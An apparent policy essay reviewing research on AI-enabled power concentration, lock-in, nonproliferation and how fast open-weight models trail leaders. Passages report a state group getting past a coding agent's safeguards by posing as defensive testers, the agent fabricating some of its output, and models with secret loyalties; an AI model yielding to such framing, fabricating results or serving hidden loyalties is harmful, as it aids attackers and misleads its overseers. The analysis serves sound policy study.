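Cotra (2026) observes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a much larger gap in capability. If capability doubles every year, for example, a developer with a three-month lead has a system about 1.2 times as capable as its rival's. If automated research cuts the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead makes its system eight times as capable.

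Nobody can really measure capability on a single scale like this. Progress might also slow when researchers run short of chips or have to wait for experiments, and then the rival would catch up. The lead is dangerous only if the developer can do something irreversible during those three months.

Cotra thinks that concentrated AI capability might let a few people gain lasting control. People increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. If one company's system became far better than every other, the police and the army would have to rely on it for protection, including protection from the system itself. The company could sell them a version loyal to its chief executive, or it could sell nothing and use the system to develop advanced weapons. A country trying to recover from a cyberattack would be in an especially weak position, because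 it could hardly refuse the company's terms.

There are reasons to expect a less dramatic outcome. Hadshar mentions that the feedback loop in AI research might never start or might soon stop. Progress might come to depend less on expensive training and more on inference, which could let more companies reach the frontier. Commercial competition could keep good models available to ordinary customers. The outcome depends on how much AI accelerates AI research and how quickly the results spread.

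### Why such rule might last

Someone who gained power in one of these ways would still have to keep it. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to help with surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents. With AI, a secret police force could read everybody's letters without employing an enormous number of readers, some of whom might sympathise with what they read.

Control over information could be even more useful to a ruler than surveillance, because people have to know that a policy is failing before they can demand a different one. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a hopeful scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements. Whether this works probably depends on who supplies the agents. In Hadshar's fictional scenario, set in the 2030s, citizens ask their AI advisers about a merger between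 the two dominant AI companies. The advisers are mostly weaker versions of those companies' models, and they argue persuasively that the merger is in the national interest.

These are ways to hold power for some years. The claim that a regime could last indefinitely rests on the lock-in argument, which is that AI could remove each of the things that have ended regimes in the past. Most of the entries in the first two columns below come from Stead and Hobbs. The third column gives reasons to doubt that AI would be enough.

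| What has ended regimes | How AI could remove it | What might remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disloyal generals, ministers or executives | AI systems carry out the leader's orders directly | Quarrels among the few who control the systems, or sabotage by those who maintain them |
| Strikes, mutinies and popular revolts | Machines do the work, policing and fighting | Work that still needs people |
| Stronger rivals abroad | A growing lead in AI keeps rivals weak | Rivals with similar AI, or with nuclear weapons |
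| The leader's death, or a slow change in values | AI systems keep applying the leader's values | Disputes over who may instruct the systems, and events the leader did not foresee |

The most unusual claim, in the row on death, is that AI could preserve a ruler's system after the ruler dies. New rulers have often changed what they inherited because they had their own ideas and nobody could stop them, but AI systems that still followed the founder's instructions could stop them. Operators can copy a model's parameters exactly, so the instructions need not drift over generations as a ruling party's ideology does.

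Exact copies do not settle what the instructions mean in a new situation, however, so someone has to decide. An unfamiliar crisis would therefore be a severe test for a locked-in regime, which might fall if its AI handled the crisis badly. If the AI handled it well, the electricity would come back on and people would get their vaccines. The society would then have recovered by most measures of resilience, even though its people would be no more able to choose a different government than before.

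Much also depends on how far the regime reaches. If it controls only one country, people elsewhere can take in refugees, preserve knowledge and show that there are other ways to live. Hadshar accepts that seizing one institution, even a powerful government, may fall far short of making all the important decisions about the future. Davidson and colleagues think anyone who wanted to rule the world might do best to begin with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country leads in superhuman AI. A coup there would be much harder to contain than one in a dependent state.

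### Estimates of the risk

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will gain control over humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem. A reader who gives the first assumption a 60% chance, and the second a 50% chance if the first holds, would get about 7%, plus any risk in cases where either assumption fails.

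Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. In the two most likely, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8%. nonplus considers these less likely mainly because a company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

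These figures are one person's guesses, as nonplus acknowledges. The ranges are wide, and the estimates combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, about smaller questions. Breaking a question into parts makes it easier to see where people disagree, but small errors in the parts can make a large difference to the answer. If four steps must all happen and each has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the overall chance is 24%. With a 60% chance for each step it is 13%, and with 80% it is 41%. Few people could say confidently which of these is right for a seizure of power using technology that does not yet exist.

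The threshold of 25 people is also very strict. A ruling party with a few thousand members could deny everyone else a say for generations without counting towards the 23%. Whether 20 or 2,000 people are preventing it makes little difference to a society that needs to change course after a crisis.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gathered many more opinions on a vaguer question. In late 2025 they ran a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Their 272 experts considered 24 risks over three rounds. "Power centralization" came fourth for severity, with a mean score of 3.47 out of 5, but its exact rank means little because the three risks above it all scored 3.49. When the experts named the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5% included power centralization,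 second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The experts gave power centralization an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments carry on as they are, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25%. That is surprisingly high for a five-year period, but it covers much more than lasting control. The experts' definition of the risk included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and greater inequality. Catastrophic harm could mean global authoritarian lock-in, a million deaths, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. An expert who expected a monopoly to overcharge its customers by that much could have given a high probability without worrying about democracy.

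Saeri and colleagues also asked experts what would happen if governments and organizations took pragmatic, cost-effective steps. The estimate for power centralization fell from 18% to 11%, while the estimate for competitive dynamics, the pressure on developers to race, fell from about 17% to 7%. The experts seem to think power centralization is harder to reduce through ordinary policy than competitive dynamics. One of them called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because those who develop AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits. However, the study left the steps largely undefined, so different experts may have had different policies in mind.

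### Governments, rivals and missing steps

Governments can restrain companies, which is a good reason to doubt the more dramatic stories about a chief executive taking over the world. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two best models because of a single licensing order from the US government, which suggests that a company in its position is far from able to overpower the state.

But the same episode makes it more plausible that a head of government could gain lasting control. An official who can make a company withdraw a model might also be able to make it change the model or hand it over for secret purposes. Whether this happens depends on courts, legislators and the company's own staff, and AI could replace at least the staff. Strong government control over AI companies lowers the risk that a company takes control, but may raise the risk that a head of government does, which nonplus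 estimates is the larger risk.

Close competition between developers offers some protection too. If three companies have equally good AI, nobody has to rely on one of them for protection against that same company. However, the LessWrong overview argues that automation would shift power away from ordinary people even in a world with several leading powers, because the AI's owners would no longer need their labour. Three equal companies could all sell to the same autocrat. Two equally strong states may deter each other from war without protecting citizens from their own governments. Cotra adds that keeping several companies level would be hard, and that a tighter race would leave them less room to make their AI safe.

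Powerful people such as generals, billionaires and members of parliament would also be worse off under someone else's permanent rule, and Hadshar expects them to "fight tooth and nail" to keep what they have. Their resistance may be the best protection, provided they notice the threat in time. Secret loyalties and gradual dependence are worrying because there may be no single moment when they obviously should act.

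In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest, but the paper is about rogue AI that overthrows governments by force. Such an AI would have to take control of the armed forces from the people who command them. A head of state who wants to stay in office for life already commands them, so the argument is less reassuring about heads of state than about rogue AI or company executives.

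A more general weakness is that the argument has many steps, and most of the evidence is about the first few. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step towards a permanent catastrophe needs its own support. People who delegate a great deal to AI may keep the right to make the final decision, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if every realistic way of reversing it disappears. There is plenty of evidence that few companies produce frontier AI, but much less that armies will replace most of their soldiers, that the replacements will obey one person rather than the law, or that the resulting regime could survive for centuries.

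Those who fear lasting control can reply that if we wait for proof of the last step, it will be too late to act. This is a fair point, but it applies to any irreversible disaster, however improbable, so evidence about the earlier steps is still needed. Outsiders could see some of those steps well in advance by tracking how much of a government's revenue comes from AI companies, how many soldiers and officials it has replaced with AI, and whether courts and opposition parties can use models as good as the government's.

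## The case for keeping frontier AI in few hands

People who want to keep frontier AI in few hands can accept that a small group might abuse it. They argue that wide access could lead to a disaster from which no society would recover, however many people were free to look for solutions afterwards. On this view, a society protects its ability to recover mainly by preventing a few kinds of crisis.

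### Inventions a civilization might not survive

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back after drawing it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

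An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose physicists had found in the 1930s that anyone could make one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed all the glass from the economy, and sooner or later people would have destroyed many cities. The knowledge would probably have survived, so a society that rebuilt far enough to make glass and electricity would have faced the same threat again. Trying many ways to recover would therefore not have helped much.

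The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned acts, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world GDP falls by more than half for over a decade.

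Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. The first three columns below follow the paper, and the last applies the types to AI.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Would keeping frontier AI in few hands help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Homemade nuclear bombs | Yes, if AI is what makes it easy |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim could not answer | Probably not, since the few holders may be those actors |
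| 2b | Very many people each do slight damage that adds up | Global warming several times worse than expected | Only if the damage comes from using AI |
| 0 | A discovery carries a hidden risk of devastating accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Only if the few are more careful than others would be |

Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would do much about Type 1 vulnerabilities, and estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut the risk by only 5–10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to destroy civilization. If the number is equally likely to be around one, ten, a hundred and so on up to a million, the range spans six factors of ten. Halving the number of willing people covers only about 0.3 of a factor of ten (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), which is 5% of that range. The same reasoning supports limiting access to very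 few people rather than somewhat fewer. If dangerous people are spread evenly among a model's users, halving the number of users achieves little, but cutting it from 100 million to 1,000 covers five factors of ten.

Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, so Bostrom turns to policing and global governance. In one scenario, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs of an attack. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Some institution would also have to make every state take part, because one state that refused could shelter attackers. For Bostrom's hypothesis, a single superpower that could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency would be enough.

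Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether such powers would be good on balance. A world government would be a single point of failure, and if it fell into the wrong hands, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative, which is the lock-in that Davidson and others fear. Bostrom also does not propose concentrating AI. His closest suggestion is that a few closely monitored companies could synthesise DNA for customers, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Developers of closed AI models do something similar when they give users access to a model but not a copy of it.

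### Keeping capabilities from terrorists

*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, by Anderljung and Hazell, argued that restricting access to some AI capabilities will probably become more necessary as systems improve. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Schmidt, and Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, turned this idea into a plan for nonproliferation. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and small rogue states.

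Under the plan, sellers of advanced chips would need licences that name the recipient, inspectors would check that the chips stayed where they should be, and chips could disable themselves after crossing an unauthorised border. Developers would protect their models' parameters from thieves and disloyal staff, and build in safeguards that detect and block malicious use.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a technology's spread should depend on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. They would let almost anyone have a technology that favours defence, and restrict one that favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. They think AI often favours attack in biology and against critical infrastructure. A new pathogen spreads while researchers are still looking for a cure. Operators of power grids and water systems may leave known software flaws unpatched for years, because the systems must run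 without interruption or because the software's maker has gone out of business. Programs that get frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, are easier to defend.

Some proponents of keeping frontier AI in few hands worry most about open-weight models, because nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. They propose an international ban on releasing the parameters of any model as capable as an expert virologist. They argue that publishing such a model may be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower, since terrorists are much more likely than states to make biological weapons.

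Hendrycks and colleagues oppose leaving frontier AI with a single holder. They think China would notice an American attempt to monopolise superintelligence and try to sabotage it. They expect several great powers to have advanced AI and to share an interest in keeping it from everybody else. For a similar reason, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

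The comparison with uranium is also the plan's weak point. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was somewhat enforceable because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium. Chips are a comparable bottleneck for training the best model, but people need fewer and fewer of them to match last year's best model.

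### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes an alternative to nonproliferation in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She agrees that AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks. But a government that wants to stop them has to restrict a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner imagines a world in which bombs need less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few large stocks, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

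Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a capability first appears in a frontier model and when it reaches widely available ones. Defenders should use this time to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do. They could train the operators of critical infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment, build up vaccine production and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Much of this does not involve AI. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) urged governments and companies to put more effort into adaptation alongside limits on AI capabilities.

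Some dates from Woodward and Rogoyski allow a rough worked example, using the capability to carry out a complete intrusion into a simulated company network without human help.

- On March 30, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that no public model could do this, although the best completed more than half of a simulated attack.
- On July 23, British and American government testers reported that the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten on a test of this kind, while the open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten.
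- Kimi K3's developer had promised to release its parameters by July 27.

If the capability first appeared just after the NCSC's report, the buffer lasted at most 119 days. It may have been longer, because an unreleased model could have had the capability earlier and a model that fails nine times in ten cannot reliably carry out an intrusion. However, ten independent attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

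Whether a 119-day buffer is long enough depends on how often an organization can update its systems. A company that updates its software every month gets about four chances to close known flaws in that time. A water utility that can take its control system offline on only one day a year has about a one-in-three chance that the day falls within the buffer.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen buffers. Developers can delay open releases, and defenders can start sooner if somebody predicts the capability. There was plenty of warning in this case. In the eighteen months before the NCSC's report, the best public models went from making almost no progress on the simulated attack to completing more than half of it.

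Defenders may have just gained another buffer before a new hacking capability reaches open-weight models. The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on December 1. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the publication followed a test in which two models solved the hardest hacking challenge that the UK's AI Security Institute has built. If that capability also takes 119 days to reach an open-weight model, counting from December 1, the buffer will end on March 30, 2027.

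Toner does not promise that this approach will work, since several dangerous capabilities could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Toner is more open to chip controls for the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which this argument does not address. Such controls can limit how many actors train frontier models, even if they cannot stop someone from running an older one. So Toner supports concentration that lasts for months or a year or two and gives everyone else time to prepare.

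### From four projects to one

Some people would go further and put frontier development under a single organization. *Taking control* (2023) proposed an international institution called MAGIC, which would be the world's only project working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. A worldwide cap on compute would keep everyone else behind. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a more aggressive approach, an American AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

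The main attraction of keeping frontier AI in few hands is an end to racing between developers. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), developers say they would like to slow down and spend more on safety, but cannot because a rival would overtake them. A single global project could set its own pace. But it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation between states, and could become very powerful compared with any one of them.

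*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted online in July 2025) describes a project that the United States would lead with its allies and the big AI companies. They would start with a pilot of one large cluster and one frontier model, then decide every year or two whether to build the next. If the pilot went well, the remaining private and national projects would join. Nobody would have to ban private training. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the project first, and eventually perhaps only to the project. The project would pass on its old chips when it upgraded.

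Belfield ranks this allied project against private projects and a purely national one on seven criteria. It comes first on five (including safety and legitimacy), second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement. Belfield thinks a national project would be the most likely of the three to be misused or to start a conflict.

Belfield also admits the drawbacks of moving "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". The move would concentrate power and give companies less freedom to experiment. Everyone might depend on one approach to the most expensive stage of training, with unintended effects. The project would be more bureaucratic than a market and would need close oversight by Congress and the courts. Belfield responds that rising costs already limit the frontier to four or five technology giants and their partners. But even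 four developers can pursue different approaches.

The allies would not gain much independence either. Belfield expects them to share the costs and be consulted, while the US government makes the decisions. An ally that disagreed could withdraw, but it might then lose access just when it needed help. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a project under direct US government control, warns that a careless or insecure project could damage national security more than the present situation does.

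Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI projects into one would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no competitors to expose its misconduct, and fewer outside experts would be able to detect a secret loyalty in its models. It would also have no commercial need to sell its best systems, so the rest of society would probably get worse AI. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but the project might ignore them once it was powerful enough.

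It is unclear how much merging Western AI projects would reduce racing overall. Western companies would stop racing one another, but regulators might achieve much of that without a merger. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine rivals' systems and publish safety research. The United States might get far enough ahead of China by pooling its compute that it could slow down later, but China could respond by merging its own projects or even blockading Taiwan.

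The best argument for merging may be security. A thief needs to breach only one project, so having more projects raises the risk of theft, just as having five independent research teams raised the chance of success in the earlier example. If each of four projects has a 10% chance of having its parameters stolen in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. A merged project would be safer even if it attracted attacks that were three times as likely to succeed, which Forethought considers a real possibility. But stricter standards could reduce the risk more than a merger. If the government made all four projects improve their security until each had a 2% chance, the combined risk would be about 8%.

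### Acting quickly

A strong centre might also respond faster in an emergency. Bostrom notes that protection might have to be in place within hours or days of a threat becoming obvious, while international agreements can take decades. Governments have to negotiate the details, opponents at home can cause delays, and one country may change its mind by the time another is ready to sign. He therefore thinks relying on countries to improvise a response would be risky. Countries could instead build the means of control in advance and leave them mostly unused, although he accepts that even this would make oppression more likely.

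The US licensing order of June 2026 shows how quickly a government can act when one company holds the models. If twenty developers in ten countries had offered equally good models, someone would have had to persuade all of them, and no one could have recalled parameters that people had already downloaded. But fast action can also be crude, and under this order American users lost access to the models too.

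Stopping a dangerous activity is easier than finding a remedy, which may depend on the local knowledge that Hayek thought central planners lack. Forethought expects a merged AI project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less innovative. Speed is a good reason to give a central body emergency powers to stop dangerous activities, but a much weaker reason to let the same body decide who may work on recovery.

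### What attackers have done so far

The first publicly reported large attack that AI carried out mostly by itself involved a closed model. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group got past the safeguards of Anthropic's coding agent by presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent then did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about thirty organizations. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's output because the agent had fabricated some of it.

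Closed access let Anthropic notice the campaign but did not prevent it. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would have seen nothing. The case is weaker evidence about whether closed access can keep AI from terrorists, because a state backed the attackers.

More attacks followed in 2026. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen the rise since September. The agency attributed it to lower costs, largely because attackers combined widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The NCSC also said that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, as CyberScoop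 reported in November.

This is good evidence that AI has made ordinary attacks cheaper and that open-weight models have played some part, but it does not show how large a part. Attackers also used closed models, and some of those who lost access to open ones would presumably turn to the resellers. The NCSC's findings favour better security over restrictions for the attacks of 2026, although many organizations have neglected basic security for years and may continue to do so. The findings provide almost no evidence about Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerability or biological weapons, because attacks that exploit poor security reveal little about whether somebody could build a weapon that no defence would stop.

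### Whether restriction disarms defenders

Restrictions also affect people who would use AI to protect themselves. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that relying too heavily on nonproliferation could weaken American security, because hardening and monitoring the systems already in use is more important. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) makes a similar point about a technology that is easy to copy, and calls for AI that detects and contains attacks automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer strengthening defences to keeping AI scarce.

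Some evidence suggests that AI benefits defenders. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of the NCSC as saying that AI enables people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. As of early November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

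Supporters of restriction reply that developers can give defenders the models first. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations early access to a powerful model to find flaws in important software. Hendrycks and colleagues would add that wide access helps little where repairs are slow. An operator who learns of a flaw in a power grid's control system may have to wait months to fix it, while an attacker with the same model can exploit it immediately.

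The reply is convincing only if the holders choose the right defenders. A large software company will probably get access, but a small waterworks or a hospital in a dependent state may not, and nobody knows in advance who will need the model after an unfamiliar shock. Government officials may also choose badly. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that government review with unknown standards and obscure rules is unlikely to make AI reliably safer. It adds that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally, and that restrictions on release would not reduce those risks.

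Restricting access to AI probably deprives fewer defenders of useful tools in biology than in computing. Millions of organizations have software to protect, but only a limited number of laboratories develop vaccines, and a government could license them to use dangerous capabilities. Licensing is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model can help with both pathogens and software. The developer of a closed model can block most requests about pathogens and still let a waterworks use the model to repair its systems. If the model's parameters are public, users can remove that safeguard, so a government that wants to restrict the biological capabilities may have to keep the whole model from the waterworks too.

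## Whether others catch up with the leaders

A government can keep a capability in few hands only while few developers can reproduce it. Those who think concentration is temporary expect that period to be short, because methods spread and training gets cheaper. A society that could not get help from the leading companies after a shock might then get it from other developers a little later. For example, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

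### Cheaper for everyone, including the leaders

Training gets cheaper because a dollar buys more computing and better algorithms need less of it. Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on compute, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. As both functions improve over time, more developers can afford a given level of performance, which is the access effect. There is also a performance effect: any given budget buys a better model, and the developer with the largest budget still gets the best one.

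Suppose a technology giant, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget. The giant reaches a new capability first. As efficiency improves, the mid-sized company reaches it too, and eventually so does the individual. By then the giant has capabilities that neither of the others can afford, so it stays ahead even though each capability spreads.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $167 million after one year and $28 million after two, even if hardware got no cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, which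 would lower those costs to about $128 million and $16 million.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, Ho and colleagues had to know how much a model improves when its developer adds compute and changes nothing else. They had suitable data for only three families of models, all from Meta, and the results differed quite a lot between families. The full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, and an older estimate was threefold.

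| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 times | $333 million | $111 million |
| 6 times | $167 million | $28 million |
| 50 times | $20 million | $400,000 |

Leading models also advance during those two years. If their cost keeps growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year, the leader will be spending $4 billion to $12 billion on its next model by the time a follower can copy the old one for $28 million. With a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is log 10 / log 6, or about 1.3 years, behind. Each doubling of the leader's budget adds nearly five months to the gap. A follower whose budget never grows therefore falls another five to eight months behind every year, even though its own models improve quickly.

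### How far behind the followers are

The measured gaps are much smaller than that. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a general index to when the open-weight model's parameters became public. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model and was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so it depends partly on when it is measured.

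Other methods give longer lags. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind on its index since January. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how a model would handle an unfamiliar emergency.

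Some trends suggest that the gap will close. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete half the time, measured in hours of human work. Open models were about 4.4 months behind, but their task length was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. However, short trends like these are unreliable, and Mozilla campaigns for open technology. Dborin's *Prediction* (June 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the gap would reach zero on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured the gap at 93 days. Dborin had also averaged 18 benchmarks, on which the gap had stayed just under five months.

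Some of the most careful measurements of how far others trail the leaders come from cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but only a model from almost seven months earlier on a long attack. In 2025 the institute had mostly measured gaps of six to ten months.

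AISI warned that this narrowing did not show whether open models would soon match the unusually large jumps that two closed models had made in April. GLM-5.3 has since matched them at least in part. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that it can build complete exploits (programs that break into a system through a flaw) without human help. Their employer, Anthropic, had announced the first model with this ability about five months earlier. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag of six to seven months, based on when closed models first reached GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 has the same kind of ability as Anthropic's model but to a lesser degree.

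Measuring a lag in months can also hide a large difference in what models accomplish. In the July test by the British and American governments, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step intrusion on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The gap in completed intrusions was larger, with Kimi K3 completing one of its ten attempts and the strongest closed models completing six or seven. On 41 tasks based on recent flaws in V8, a piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best closed models did on about 20.

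The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. Ordinary customers would face those safeguards, so the gap on security work between the models people can actually use may be smaller than the one measured. Kimi K3's overall cyber score also has a wide margin of error because it rests on that single set of 41 tasks.

### What public comparisons miss

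Most of these comparisons measure the lag from when a closed model becomes available, but its developer has had it for longer. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it two months after the release, outsiders measure a lag of two months when the real lag is closer to five. Open-weight developers also have private models, which shortens the real lag, but some release theirs quickly. Moonshot, for example, planned to publish Kimi K3's parameters within eleven days of presenting the model.

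A follower can also stay the same number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A follower three months behind was therefore about 0.006 worse on this measure under the old trend and is about 0.039 worse under the new one.

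The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which may not be typical. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that such figures cover only the first stage of training and leave out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write useful programs. The sevenfold change therefore does not imply a sevenfold change in what the models can do for people, but it is a good reason not to assume that a steady lag in months means a steady lag in ability.

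### What may widen the gap

The leaders' own AI may be helping them pull ahead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent more than eleven weeks at the company. They estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On benchmarks, the figure was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

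How this affects the gap depends on whether the followers speed up too. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader doubles its pace. If the follower keeps its old pace, it will be eight months behind after a year and fourteen after two. If it also doubles its pace, the lag will shrink to two months, although the difference in capability will stay the same.

When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. Anthropic may be pulling away from the rest, but METR also suggests more ordinary explanations, such as earlier Anthropic scores that were too low, and could not determine which is right. Followers can also use AI in their research, including the leaders' public models but not the models the leaders keep private.

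Whether others catch up depends as much on secrecy as on speed. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues had already noticed that developers were publishing less. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 four years later. The access effect works quickly only if followers learn the better methods, and they increasingly have to rediscover them, hire people who know them or wait for a leak.

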